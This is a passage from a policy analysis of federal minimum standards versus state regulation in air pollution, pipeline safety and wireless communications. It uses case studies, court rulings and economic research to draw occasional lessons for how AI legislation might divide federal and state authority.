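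## Factories and power plants: whether states go beyond a federal minimum

The Clean Air Act allows stricter state standards for new cars only through California's waiver, but for factories and power plants it sets a federal minimum that every state may exceed. Buzbee and other defenders of a floor expect states to use that freedom when federal rules fall behind. Some have, but many have passed laws that give it up.

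### How the minimum works

The 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act told EPA to set national ambient air quality standards, which limit how much of a pollutant the outdoor air may contain. The first limit for particulates (soot, dust and similar matter) was a yearly average of 75 micrograms per cubic meter. Each state must then write a state implementation plan, which explains how it will bring its air within the limits. In areas where the air is too dirty, the plan also sets rules for individual plants. EPA must approve the plan.

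Congress may not order a state to write a plan, so it penalizes states that refuse. According to *When Is Two a Crowd?* (2007), by the law professor Jonathan Adler, a state that misses a deadline or submits an inadequate plan can lose federal highway money, new factories there may have to offset more pollution, and EPA can write and enforce a plan of its own. Citizens can sue EPA to make it act. Dwyer (1997), in *The Role of State Law in an Era of Federal Preemption*, explains that Congress needed state employees even more than local knowledge. State environmental agencies together were larger than EPA. He adds that, for political reasons, EPA had seldom cut off a state's money.

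Section 116 of the Clean Air Act lets states set rules at least as strict as the federal ones. California has used this freedom to set the country's tightest standards for ozone and particulates, according to *California Out in Front* (2007).

Under a national limit on air pollution, the rules for a factory depend on its county. In a county that exceeds the limit (a "nonattainment" county), a company that builds or expands a polluting plant must reach the lowest achievable emission rate whatever the cost, and must find matching emission cuts elsewhere in the county. In a county within the limit, officials consider cost when they decide what pollution-control equipment a large new plant needs.

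A state can also control its own factories and still have dirty air, because it has no power over upwind plants in other states. Federal law therefore requires each state's plan to prohibit emissions that contribute significantly to another state's failure to meet the limits, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Clean Air Act's Good Neighbor Provision* explains.

### How many states go further

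Political scientist Matthew Potoski surveyed state clean air programs and found that a substantial number of states exceeded EPA's standards across a broad variety of programs (*Clean Air Federalism*, 2001). States strengthened their programs in response to what citizens wanted, and he did not find them weakening programs under economic pressure.

A later survey, the National Association of Clean Air Agencies' *Restrictions on the Stringency of State and Local Air Quality Programs* (2014), is less encouraging. Of the 43 states it covers, counting the District of Columbia, five said they could never adopt rules stricter than the federal ones, 18 said they could do so only in special circumstances, and 20 said they were free to. The usual obstacle was state law or regulation. Of the 38 agencies that could go further at least in some circumstances, 19 said they sometimes did, 16 said they did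 so infrequently and two said they never did. City and county agencies had more freedom. Among these, 26 of 29 faced no bar, but 12 of them seldom or never went further.

The two surveys can both be right. Most of the restrictive laws have exceptions, such as when public health requires a stricter rule, and a state can exceed one federal standard while following the rest exactly. The association also had a reason to stress the obstacles, because it wanted stronger federal rules.

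Many of these laws are decades old. Adler cites a count of nearly twenty states that passed at least one between 1987 and 1995. States are still passing them. Alabama, Tennessee and Utah have enacted laws that require state regulators to meet a higher burden of scientific proof before they exceed federal standards, according to Bloomberg Law's *Red States' Sound Science Laws Echo Trump Regulatory Overhaul* (2026). These laws restrict agencies, but a legislature can still pass a stricter statute. California, New York and Illinois wrote their frontier AI rules as statutes, so a law of this kind would not have stopped them.

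### Whether states compete by relaxing their rules

McGarity supports a federal minimum mainly because it prevents a "race to the bottom," in which states weaken their rules to attract industry. But states do most of the inspecting and fining, so a state that wants to please a factory owner can keep the federal standard on its books and stop checking whether the factory meets it.

Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, tested whether a state's effort to enforce federal air, water and hazardous waste law changed with that of the states it competes with for investment, using yearly records from 1985 to 2000. It did, but that alone does not show a race to the bottom, which requires states to follow their rivals down and not up. He found in his dissertation, *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement* (2007), that some states reduced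 their effort under competition and others increased it.

Longer records have produced different findings. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, examined 35 years of enforcement of federal air pollution and surface mining law and found the lopsided pattern that race-to-the-bottom theory predicts. For mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, studied state laws that forbid agencies to exceed federal standards and found that they spread through competition between neighboring states and between states with similar economies.

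States can also use their discretion in planning to avoid hard choices. *States keep up with ozone mandates* (2012) reports that Andrew Pegues and Daniel Cohan at Rice University compared seven ozone plans with air quality measured in 2009. Cohan said that five states had claimed they would meet the standard and then missed it. In most of these cases, the state's own model had correctly predicted failure, but the state had departed from EPA's method in a way that let it claim success.

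This evidence favors a federal minimum and suggests that the minimum needs federal enforcement. It does not show how far state regulation would have weakened without a federal minimum, because every state in these studies was already subject to federal law.

### Whether a federal minimum discourages states

Adler argues that a federal floor can leave some states with less protection than they would have chosen for themselves. This could happen through what he calls signaling, in which legislators take the federal standard as expert evidence of how much protection is enough and relax a stricter state rule. It could also happen through crowding out, in which a state that would have regulated later never does because the federal rule already supplies most of the benefit.

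Crowding out depends on the fixed cost of a new program. Suppose a state's residents would gain $100 million from a cap of 7, and that passing the law, hiring staff and defending the rule in court would cost $30 million. Without a federal law, the state acts. If a federal cap of 10 already gives residents $80 million of that gain, because the first cuts in pollution are usually the most valuable, the state's own program would add only $20 million in benefits and still cost $30 million, so the state stays at 10.

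The hypothetical caps below show how the two effects could combine. State A has little interest in clean air, State B becomes stricter as it grows richer, and State C is strict from the start.

| State | Eventual cap with no federal law | Federal floor of 10, and states still go further | Federal floor of 10, with signaling and crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 10 |
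| C | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Average | 9 | 7.7 | 10 |

In the last column, the federal floor makes State A cleaner but leaves the three states dirtier on average than if Congress had done nothing. Adler thinks signaling alone is unlikely to cause so large a reversal, but he expects crowding out to grow as more states reach the point where they would have acted on their own.

For factory pollution, the fixed-cost part of the argument is fairly weak. The Clean Air Act already requires states to have inspectors, permits and plans, so tightening one rule costs much less than creating a program. Federal research also makes state rules cheaper to write, as Adler acknowledges. States still face the political difficulty of passing any rule and of getting credit from voters who cannot tell which government cleaned their air.

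Signaling has better support, because so many states have made the federal minimum their own maximum. But if Woods is right that competition spread these laws, legislators were probably thinking more about jobs than about EPA's expertise, and the same competition would have pushed them toward weak rules even without a federal law. Potoski's results also count against a strong version of Adler's claim.

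One detail in the association's survey supports Adler more strongly. All but one of the 43 states could regulate a pollutant with no federal standard, but over half faced limits once a federal standard existed. One agency pointed out that a weak federal rule can therefore be worse than none. If Congress passed a token AI standard, agencies in a state that applied such limits to AI could lose power they have now, even if the federal standard were a floor that preserved every stricter state rule.

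Adler tests the theory on wetlands because the federal government regulates them directly and offers states little reward for taking part. Massachusetts began requiring permits to fill coastal wetlands in 1963. By 1975, when federal regulation started, every coastal state in the lower 48 except Texas had some wetland law. The remaining states seem to have acted more slowly after that. This is consistent with federal regulation crowding out state laws, but the fourteen states with the largest share of wetlands had all acted by then, so the rest may have been slower because they had less to protect. Adler calls this history far from conclusive.

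A more direct test is what states do when the federal government withdraws. In 2001 the Supreme Court removed federal protection from some isolated wetlands. Adler cites a count of at least 19 states that then enacted or recommended laws to fill the gap, and Ohio passed an emergency measure within months. The quick response suggests that some states had been relying on the federal rule. After the Court narrowed federal protection again in 2023, *States Can Impose More Environmental Regulations. That Doesn't Mean They Should* (Russell, Yates and Jenkins, 2026) counted 12 states whose policies prohibit regulating beyond the remaining federal baseline. In those states, a smaller federal role means less protection unless the legislature changes the policy.

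The same question is about to arise in air regulation. EPA is reconsidering its greenhouse-gas rules for power plants and its standards for oil and gas operations, according to Morgan Lewis' *Greenhouse Gas and Chemical Regulation Shifts as Federal Rollbacks Meet State Action* (2026). Section 116 of the Clean Air Act lets states keep or adopt stricter rules, but many state agencies have only limited freedom to do so.

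### What the minimum did for health

The national limit on particulates gave economists an unusually good way to measure its effects. In 1972, the first year of enforcement, a county whose air had averaged 76 micrograms in 1970 faced strict rules for its factories, while an otherwise similar county that had averaged 74 did not. Chay and Greenstone (2003), in *Air Quality, Infant Mortality, and the Clean Air Act of 1970*, compared counties on either side of the limit. They studied infants because an adult's health reflects decades of exposure, often in several places.

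Before 1972, particulates followed similar trends in the regulated counties and the others. Between 1971 and 1974 they fell by about 20 micrograms in the regulated counties and by 3 in the others, mostly in the first year. That year, the rules reduced particulates in the regulated counties by about 10 percent and infant deaths by 4 to 5 percent. Chay and Greenstone estimate that roughly 1,300 more infants would have died in 1972 without the act.

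Several checks support this reading. Infant deaths fell abruptly at the regulatory line, where the counties' other characteristics did not change. Infant deaths from accidents and homicides, which pollution should not affect, showed no matching fall. The later evidence is weaker, because the gap in infant deaths between the two groups partly reopened in 1973 and 1974. Some of that rebound occurred because the regulated counties' other characteristics worsened. Chay and Greenstone also had to infer which counties EPA had placed under the strict rules, because they could not obtain the original list.

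An earlier study by the same economists, *The Impact of Air Pollution on Infant Mortality* (Chay and Greenstone, 1999), found a similar effect in the recession of the early 1980s, which closed or slowed factories in some places much more than in others. A 1 percent fall in particulates reduced infant deaths by about 0.35 percent, compared with 0.5 percent in 1972. This supports the link between pollution and deaths, but it doesn't measure the effect of regulation. The harm also lasts beyond infancy. *Every Breath You Take, Every Dollar You'll Make* (Isen, Rossin-Slater and Walker) compared people born in the same counties before and after the 1970 act cleaned the air, and found that those born in dirtier years were less likely to be in the labor force as adults.

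Whether states would have achieved this anyway is disputed. The Cato Institute (1998) called it a myth that states were slow to act before 1970, while Chay and Greenstone say that few had imposed strict rules on polluters. Gradual state progress does not easily explain the sudden drop in 1972, which was concentrated in the counties that federal law singled out. But the drop cannot show what states would have done on their own by 1980.

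### What the minimum cost

Greenstone's 2002 study of manufacturers, as Chay and Greenstone summarize it, found modest reductions in jobs, investment and output at polluting plants in counties that missed the standards. The particulate rules contributed little to the job losses, which came mostly from the rules on other pollutants. Comparing counties this way can overstate the national loss, because a factory that moves from a regulated county to an unregulated one widens the gap between them even if the country loses no jobs.

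*The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) avoids part of this problem by measuring productivity, the amount a plant produces from given labor, equipment and materials. Pollution controls use workers and equipment without adding to output, so productivity should fall. The study uses nearly 1.2 million annual plant records from 1972 to 1993 to compare heavy polluters with cleaner plants in the same county, before and after the county's status changed.

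Polluting plants that survived in regulated counties produced 2.6 percent less from the same inputs. The true loss was probably larger, because the records measure output in dollars, and higher prices can mask a drop in production. At concrete plants, where the economists could measure output in cubic yards, prices rose 2.7 percent under the strict rules. The comparison also left out plants that closed. After correcting for price increases and closures, the economists put the loss at 4.8 percent, or about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars, nearly 9 percent of manufacturing profits.

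The burden was very uneven. Makers of organic chemicals lost about 17 percent, while carbon monoxide rules seem to have raised measured productivity at oil refineries. The $21 billion cost and the 1,300 infant deaths are not comparable, because the cost covers rules on four pollutants over two decades, while the deaths are for one pollutant, one year and one age group.

These costs are less useful than they seem for choosing between a floor and a ceiling, because they come from meeting the federal standard. Companies would have paid them even if Congress had barred states from going further. The extra cost of choosing a floor is whatever stricter states add, which the study does not measure. Greenstone and colleagues note that a few states and localities, such as California, have stricter rules that their data do not capture.

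### What the stricter states added

The estimated health gains are also due mainly to the federal minimum. In some versions of their analysis, Chay and Greenstone compared only counties within the same state, which removes the effect of any rule a state applied equally everywhere. Particulates still fell more in the regulated counties. States deserve part of the credit because they wrote and enforced many of the plant rules, but they did so to meet a federal target, under the threat of a federal takeover.

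No comparable study isolates what states gained by going beyond the federal minimum for factories. The nearest evidence is the Rice comparison of ozone plans, which covers only seven plans. Average ozone in areas that had exceeded the federal limit fell by 13 parts per billion in six years. Outside California, most of the emission cuts in the plans came from federal policies, including those for vehicles and power plants. The vehicle rules belong to the part of the act that works as a ceiling, so not all of the federal share is due to the floor. California was the exception, but it also has stricter rules for cars, and the comparison cannot separate their effect from that of its factory rules.

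## Pipelines: what follows when the only permitted standard is slow to change

The Clean Air Act sets a ceiling for new cars and a floor for factories. The Pipeline Safety Act uses both designs. A state may add to the federal safety rules for a pipeline that serves only that state, but only the federal rules apply to interstate lines. If those rules become outdated, no state may fill the gap, which was Buzbee's main worry about aging standards.

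### Which rules apply to which line

Congress began regulating the safety of gas pipelines in 1968 and of lines for oil and other hazardous liquids in 1979, and merged the two laws in 1992. The Department of Transportation writes the standards, now through its Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA). A state may not "adopt or continue in force safety standards" for interstate lines (49 U.S.C. § 60104). It may impose stricter standards on intrastate lines if they are compatible with the federal minimum and the state holds a current federal certification. For that certification, the state agency must declare every year that it has authority over the lines and has adopted the federal standards or is taking steps to do so (§ 60105).

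States also inspect pipelines. Section 60106 lets the department have a state help oversee interstate lines, and another section lets it appoint a state as its agent for inspections. On the same day, an inspector from Washington State might enforce the state's own rules at an intrastate line and only federal rules at an interstate one.

Whether a pipeline counts as interstate depends on more than its location. A liquid line is interstate if it carries its product between a place in one state and a place outside it, so a ten-mile line that never leaves California can be interstate if the oil in it came from outside the state. A gas line is intrastate if it moves gas within a state and falls outside the authority of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the interstate gas trade.

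### Bellingham, and what a city may ask for

On June 10, 1999, an Olympic Pipe Line Company pipeline burst in Bellingham, Washington, and released about 237,000 gallons of gasoline into a creek. The gasoline caught fire an hour and a half later, and the accident killed two 10-year-old boys and an 18-year-old man. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the causes in *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002). A contractor had damaged the pipe in 1994. Olympic's inspection devices later detected anomalies, but the company misjudged them and did not dig up the pipe to examine it. It also opened a new terminal without testing all the safety devices under realistic conditions. On the day of the accident, the computer system that ran the pipeline stopped responding while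 an employee was adding records to it. A valve closed, pressure rose, and the weakened pipe ruptured.

Federal inspectors had visited Olympic three months earlier. Their letter raised four concerns, including corroded bolts, but alleged no violations and did not mention the untested relief valve at the terminal. After the accident, the same office proposed a penalty of $3.05 million, its highest ever, partly for that valve and for the anomalies the company had ignored. By the regulator's account, much of what went wrong already broke federal rules, so a second team of inspectors might have helped more than a stricter federal standard. The NTSB did find one weak federal standard, on how companies must test relief valves.

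In response, a new federal rule required companies to act on dents in the top of a pipe within 60 days. Washington State passed its own pipeline law, took on inspecting interstate lines as the department's agent, and drafted rules for intrastate liquid lines in workshops that Olympic and the city of Bellingham attended, according to the Washington State Register's *WSR 02-18-032*.

Bellingham had unusual leverage because Olympic had let its contract to use the city's land lapse. Cascadia Daily News' *Bellingham's tragedy was pivotal moment for national, state pipeline safety rules* describes how the city refused to let business resume as usual, and the line stayed shut for nearly two years. Olympic gave the city some oversight and agreed to a hydrostatic test, which fills the pipe with water at above-normal pressure. It tested sections in Bellingham and two other cities, and the pipe failed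 along a seam each time.

Seattle then demanded the same test for a branch line that passes elementary schools and runs under an interstate highway. The federal pipeline office told the city that the test was unnecessary. When Seattle threatened to shut the branch, Olympic sued and won. In *Olympic Pipe Line v. City of Seattle*, Judge Gould (2006) found that the city had no federal authority to regulate either interstate or intrastate pipelines, so he did not need to decide which kind the branch was. Olympic had accepted safety terms in its contract with the city, but a company cannot waive preemption, because preemption allocates power between governments.

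The three failed hydrostatic tests revealed defects that Olympic had missed elsewhere, though the Seattle branch may have had none. But a federal office had the power to decide whether to check, and that office had alleged no violations at Olympic three months before the Bellingham accident.

Cities kept some powers over pipelines. The trial court did not count Seattle's demand for liability insurance as a safety rule. MRSC's *Transmission Pipeline Regulation and Franchising*, a guide for Washington's local governments, covers land-use planning and model ordinances. A city can plan new schools away from a pipeline, but it cannot order a test of the pipeline beside an existing school. Gould also left open an exception for a government acting as an ordinary customer or landlord, but Seattle did not qualify because it was trying to protect the public. A state that sets safety terms when it buys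 AI systems would want those terms to serve its own needs as a customer.

### San Bruno, where the state had the power

On September 9, 2010, a gas line exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The line, owned by the utility PG&E, was intrastate, so California was responsible for inspecting it and could have set stricter rules for it than the federal ones.

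The NTSB's *Pipeline Accident Report* on the San Bruno explosion puts most of the blame on PG&E, which installed defective pipe in 1956 and ran a safety program that never found it. But the report also faults the federal and California governments for exempting older lines from pressure tests that would probably have exposed the defect. California created its exemption in 1961, nine years before the federal government. The state's utilities commission also failed to notice how poor PG&E's safety program was. City and County of San Francisco (2011) told the commission that it had too few inspectors, and that its audits and PHMSA's both showed little understanding of PG&E's aging system. An NTSB member called the disaster "a failure of the entire system," according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Bruno pipeline explosion*.

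A federal floor allows states to set stricter rules but doesn't require them to. California had that permission for decades, yet it made the same mistake as the federal government, and did so earlier. It was quicker to act after the explosion, however. In June 2011, nine months later, the commission ordered utilities to test or replace every transmission line that lacked a proper pressure test. The comparable federal rule came in October 2019 and gives companies until 2035 to finish.

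### Half a century to a valve rule

Gas fed the San Bruno fire for 95 minutes because PG&E had to send workers to close valves by hand. An automatic valve closes when the pressure drops, and a controller can close a remote one from a control room. The NTSB had wanted faster shut-off since 1971.

| Date | Step toward a federal rule on shut-off valves |
|---|---|
| 1971 | The NTSB recommends standards for shutting down failed gas lines quickly |
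| 1995 | After an explosion in Edison, New Jersey, it asks for automatic or remote valves on high-pressure lines in urban areas |
| 1996 | Congress orders a study of remote valves |
| 1999 | The Department of Transportation finds that they work but cost more than they save |
| 2003 | A federal rule lets each gas company decide, based on its own risk analysis |
| August 2011 | After San Bruno, the NTSB asks for a firm requirement |
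| January 2012 | Congress tells the department to require the valves on new and replaced lines within two years, if appropriate |
| February 2020 | PHMSA proposes a rule |
| April 2022 | PHMSA issues the final rule, for larger lines that companies build or replace from April 2023 |

When Hall (2020) testified for the NTSB to a California Senate committee in October 2020, the valve recommendation was still open, although the board had closed 33 of its 39 San Bruno recommendations. The final rule came 51 years after the first recommendation. That is longer than the federal limits on radio-frequency exposure, which date from 1996, have gone without an update.

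Neglect is only part of the explanation. A gas explosion does much of its damage in the first minutes, before any valve could close, and a valve that closes by mistake can cut off heat to a city. The benefit of valves is easier to measure on liquid pipelines. After the Bellingham accident, consultants calculated how much gasoline would drain from a rupture at each point on Olympic's line. The NTSB reports that extra remote valves cut the worst case on one long section from 7,733 barrels to 3,943. Olympic added them because the federal office ordered a review of its valves. The regulator could therefore impose on one company, after an accident, what it had not required of the others.

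California moved much faster for its intrastate lines. In October 2011, thirteen months after the San Bruno explosion, it passed a law requiring automatic or remote valves on gas transmission lines that run through densely populated areas or cross active earthquake faults, but it had no power to require them on interstate lines.

The 2022 rule does not cover existing pipe, partly because section 60104 of the statute exempts existing lines from new design and construction standards. A pipe from 1956 can therefore keep its manual valves until the company replaces the pipe, unless a state with authority over it requires more. A similar clause in an AI statute would do less harm, since developers replace models far more often than utilities replace pipes.

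### Satartia and the county setbacks

On February 22, 2020, a rain-soaked slope slid and broke a carbon dioxide pipeline near the village of Satartia, Mississippi. Carbon dioxide is heavier than air, so the cloud stayed low and drifted into the village. The gas displaces oxygen, which can make people pass out and car engines stall. About 200 people evacuated and 45 sought medical care, but nobody died. PHMSA's investigation found that the operator, Denbury, had underestimated how far a cloud could travel and had not told local emergency crews what they were facing. The line continued into Louisiana, so Mississippi had no authority over its safety.

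Federal rules covered carbon dioxide only in the dense, highly compressed form that companies usually ship. The January 2012 law that dealt with valves had also required the department to write standards for the gas form. After Satartia, PHMSA announced plans for a broader rule, and in January 2025 it released a proposal that would have required better modeling of how a cloud spreads and more training for local responders. The new Trump administration froze pending regulations days later, and PHMSA withdrew the proposal before it reached the Federal Register. Five years after the accident, the rules on modeling and training were still the ones that had applied to Denbury.

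Meanwhile, companies were planning new carbon dioxide lines across the Midwest. Two Iowa counties on the route of a five-state line required minimum distances from buildings, called setbacks, and emergency response plans. A federal appeals court struck down these rules in *Couser v. Shelby County* (2025), according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan's *Enbridge Energy v. Whitmer* (2025). The Pipeline Safety Act does not let the department choose a pipeline's route, and many courts have concluded that routing belongs to the states. But the appeals court found that safety was the "primary motivation" for the setbacks, so it treated them as safety standards.

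A county's motive can therefore matter more than the distance it chooses. Suppose two counties each keep pipelines 1,000 feet from houses, one to protect residents from leaks and the other to leave room for the town to grow. Federal law displaces the first rule, but the second may survive. A county cannot set a pipeline's route for safety, the reason its residents care about most, even though the federal government cannot set a route at all. The test also gives counties an incentive to hide their reasons. Any AI statute that preserves one kind of state rule and displaces another would lead to the same disputes over motive, unless Congress defined the categories by what a rule requires.

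States have found other ways to act. In 2024 Illinois suspended new carbon dioxide lines for up to two years while it waited for the federal rule. In 2025 South Dakota barred developers of these lines from using eminent domain, the power to force an owner to sell land, and California decided to write its own rules for intrastate lines, at least as protective as the withdrawn federal draft. The South Dakota law is probably worse for an investor than a strict safety standard would have been, because a company can meet a standard by spending more, but better engineering does not get it a right of way.

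### What accident records can show

Most states have gone beyond the federal requirements for intrastate lines to some extent. The National Association of Pipeline Safety Representatives, whose members run the state programs, publishes a compendium, with hundreds of entries, of state requirements that exceed the federal ones. Many set rules for local gas systems, such as how often a utility must check for leaks. The compendium also includes "initiatives," some of which are practices rather than binding rules, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much stricter a state is.

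Accident rates for interstate lines and for intrastate lines, where states may go further than the federal standard, are easy to calculate but much harder to interpret. PHMSA's accident reports record whether a line is interstate, and companies report their mileage. But local distribution lines, which bring gas to homes and shops, make up more than two thirds of the country's pipeline mileage, account for most pipeline deaths, and are nearly all intrastate. They run beneath streets and into buildings, where a small leak can kill. Limiting the comparison to large transmission lines removes that problem but leaves differences in age, product, pressure and the number of people living nearby.

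The invented figures below show how misleading the overall rate can be. In them, intrastate lines are safer for both new and old pipe.

| | Interstate lines | Intrastate lines |
|---|---|---|
| Miles of new pipe | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| Accidents per 1,000 miles of new pipe | 2 | 1 |
| Miles of old pipe | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Accidents per 1,000 miles of old pipe | 10 | 8 |
| Total accidents on 10,000 miles | 28 | 66 |

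The intrastate group still has more than twice as many accidents, because most of its pipe is old. With different mileage, the same method could make the states look better than they are. Regulation of the two groups also overlaps, since the federal minimum applies to both and state employees inspect some interstate lines. A better test would follow similar lines before and after one state tightened its rules, much as Chay and Greenstone compared counties on either side of the federal pollution limit.

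### The case for one rule along the whole line

A restriction on a pipeline in one state affects everyone connected to the line. If federal rules allow a line through three states to run at 1,000 pounds per square inch but the middle state caps it at 800, less oil reaches the third state, even though that state's own rules have not changed. A federal judge in Minnesota wrote in 1987 that letting every landowner along a line set safety standards would defeat Congress's goal of a national standard, and Gould relied on that passage in the Seattle case. Pipelines also fit the fifth row of Glicksman and Levy's test, which covers facilities that everyone wants somewhere else. A state that a line merely crosses bears the risk of a spill and gets little of the oil, so it has reason to over-regulate.

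The argument for a single federal standard is strongest against state rules that stop or slow the flow. Requiring a remote valve at a river crossing, or training for the local fire department, raises the operator's costs but hardly changes what reaches the next state. Federal gas rules already require extra safety margins where more people live, so companies are used to building one line to different specifications along its length.

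Michigan's attempt to close Enbridge's Line 5 is the clearest example of a state restriction with effects beyond the state's borders. The line carries up to 540,000 barrels a day of oil and natural gas liquids for 645 miles, from Wisconsin through Michigan to Canada, including four miles under the Straits of Mackinac, between Lakes Michigan and Huron. A tugboat's anchor dented the line there in 2018, and Michigan found in 2020 that cables or anchors had hit it again. In November 2020 Governor Gretchen Whitmer revoked the 1953 easement that lets Enbridge use the lakebed and ordered the crossing closed, which would have shut the entire line. By Enbridge's figures, Line 5 supplies 55 percent of Michigan's propane.

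Enbridge sued, and on December 17, 2025, the federal district court barred the shutdown. The judge reasoned that an order to stop operating a line because it might spill is a safety standard, whatever the state calls it. Michigan had also relied on conditions in the easement, such as a support at least every 75 feet. Those conditions were older than the federal statute, but the statute also bars states from letting existing safety standards "continue in force." The judge rejected Michigan's reliance on its duty to protect public waters because the state had used that duty to make a safety judgment. He allowed that Michigan might be right about the policy but held that "it was not their call to make." He also found that the order interfered with foreign policy, since the United States and Canada both opposed it.

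PHMSA can shut down a dangerous line itself, and Congress responded to the anchor strike by requiring companies to assess the risk from anchors. Michigan's case was also weaker because its easement had no end date. In a 2022 case, a Wisconsin court rejected Enbridge's preemption argument against a tribe whose easement had expired, because the act does not force a landowner to grant a new one.

Whitmer appealed, and the state argues that one approval in 1953 cannot bind it forever (Michigan Governor's Office, *Gov. Whitmer Takes Legal Action*, 2026). The appeal was still open in November (Jones, *Line 5 Permits Face New Michigan Court Tests*, 2026). In April, the U.S. Supreme Court voted 9 to 0 to return a separate suit by the state attorney general to state court. The state judge has paused that suit until the appeal ends, according to the Michigan Attorney General's announcement of the ruling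 (2026).

Michigan still controls permits for new construction. Enbridge wants to move the crossing into a tunnel, which it says would greatly reduce the chance of a spill. In July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court told regulators to reconsider their approval, partly because they had not asked whether a tunnel would keep the line running longer (Collins 2026, *Michigan Supreme Court rejects permit for Enbridge oil pipeline under Great Lakes*). On November 24 Whitmer ordered the state's environmental agency to suspend action on its tunnel permits (Michigan Advance 2026, *Whitmer orders state to pause Line 5 tunnel permits over legal concerns*). For now, the state can block the tunnel but cannot shut down the existing line, so oil keeps flowing through the exposed pipes that worried both sides.

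Enbridge told Michigan Advance that PHMSA had taken no action against Line 5, "underscoring its safe operation." Olympic could have made much the same claim in the spring of 1999, shortly before its pipeline ruptured in Bellingham, Washington, that June, killing three people.

### Who decides which side a line is on

The Las Flores pipeline in California shows how much can depend on whether a line is classified as interstate or intrastate. In 2015 a corroded section ruptured and spilled oil at Refugio Beach, and the line stayed closed for a decade. A Santa Barbara County official said at the time that it was the only line of its kind in the county without a required automatic shut-off valve, because of a court fight in the 1980s over who could regulate it. Federal regulators oversaw the line when it broke but later classified it as intrastate, which put the state fire marshal in charge.

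Sable Offshore, a Texas company, acquired the line in 2024 and wanted to restart it. In October 2025 the fire marshal told Sable that its restart plan was not yet approved because the company had not made certain repairs within the required 180 days. The next month Sable asked PHMSA to reclassify the line as interstate, as the Santa Maria Sun reported in *Court rules in favor of Sable on restart plan for now*. PHMSA agreed on December 17, three weeks after Sable's letter, according to the agency's reply attached to California's *Petition for Review* (2026). Five days later it approved the restart plan. It also issued an emergency permit waiving some requirements, which the administration justified by the president's declaration of an energy emergency, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's Sable Pipeline Suit Tests 'Energy Emergency' Reach*.

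PHMSA's reading has some support in the statute, which treats a line as interstate if it carries oil between a state and a place outside it. The oil comes from platforms in federal waters, outside California. The California Attorney General answers that the pipeline itself begins onshore, in Santa Barbara County. Neither the pipe nor the source of the oil changed between the two classifications, but the state had withheld its approval in the meantime.

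Court rulings have been mixed. On December 31 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the emergency permit (Bloomberg Law, *Sable Gets Go-Ahead to Restart Controversial California Pipeline*, 2025). In February a state judge held that Sable still needed the fire marshal's waiver (Baustin, *Judge keeps California oil pipeline under state authority*, 2026). In June PHMSA granted a new special permit, and the federal government then argued that this made California's challenge to the earlier orders moot (Mealey's, *Calif. Asks 9th Circuit To Vacate Pipeline Orders*, 2026). California challenged the new permit on July 20.

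Under the House's draft AI bill, a state's power would similarly depend on whether its law regulates developing a model or deploying one. If a federal agency could settle that question case by case, a company that lost a dispute with a state could ask the agency to move the boundary between the two.

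## Wireless and broadband: removing state rules with and without a federal replacement

PHMSA reclassified the Las Flores pipeline under a power that Congress had given it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate communication by radio, wire and cable, tried to bar state broadband rules without such a power. It did so after giving up most of its own authority over broadband, and the courts stopped it. In wireless, Congress itself ended state control of mobile phone rates in 1993 and local control of antenna emissions in 1996, and both restrictions are still in force.

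### How Congress took mobile rates away from the states

When cellular service began in 1983, the FCC licensed two companies in each city, and roughly half the states came to regulate what those companies charged. Congress took that power away in 1993. Section 332(c)(3) of the Communications Act, as reproduced in Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014), denies state and local governments "any authority to regulate the entry of or the rates charged by" a mobile service, but still lets states regulate "the other terms and conditions." A federal appeals court explained in *Cellco Partnership v. Mike Hatch* that an earlier version, from 1982, applied only to private radio systems and did not limit state power over carriers serving the public.

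Congress kept a light federal rule in place of the state ones. Mobile companies remained common carriers, which must serve the public on just and reasonable terms. The FCC could not excuse them from that duty, but it did excuse them from filing their prices with the government.

The statute also let a state ask the FCC for permission to control rates, but the state had to show that market conditions did not protect customers from unreasonable prices. Several states that already regulated rates applied, including California, New York and Connecticut, and the FCC turned them down in 1995. The agency accepted that two companies per city did not amount to full competition, but it expected new competitors soon and found the states' evidence insufficient.

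California has had far more success getting vehicle waivers than states have had getting permission to regulate mobile rates, and the burden of proof probably explains much of the difference. Both systems let states seek an exception, but EPA must grant a waiver unless it finds a reason to refuse, while a state that wants to regulate mobile rates has to prove its case to the FCC, which favors competition.

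Most later disputes have been about whether a state law regulates rates or other contract terms. Minnesota required mobile companies to get a customer's consent before making certain changes to a contract. In *Cellco* the court struck the law down, reasoning that it would freeze a customer's rate until the customer agreed to a new one. In 2005 the FCC tried to broaden what counts as rate regulation, declaring that states could not require or prohibit separate line items on phone bills because such rules also regulated rates.

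Suppose a company charges $40 a month plus a $2 "regulatory fee." A state ban on the separate fee would change the bill but not the price, because the company could simply charge $42. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the FCC, which means an agency cannot enlarge a ceiling by redefining its main word. FindLaw's commentary *NARUSCA v. FCC* describes how the court relied on the presumption against preemption.

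### Whether state regulation had kept prices high

Jerry Hausman, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared cellular prices in regulated and unregulated states shortly before the change. He found prices about 15 percent higher in the regulated states, after allowing for other differences between cities. He did the study as an expert for the cellular industry, which used it to oppose states that wanted to keep regulating.

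His result is plausible because some states made companies announce price changes in advance. Suppose one of two carriers must give 30 days' notice before cutting its monthly price from $50 to $45. Its rival can announce the same cut the next day, so the first carrier loses $5 a month per customer and gains no new ones. Neither carrier therefore has much reason to cut its price.

But states had not adopted regulation at random. California and New York, which regulated, had crowded cities where demand for a limited number of radio channels would have pushed prices up even without regulation. Adjusting statistically for income or population removes only part of that difference. High prices may also have led some states to regulate, in which case the comparison would make regulation look worse than it was.

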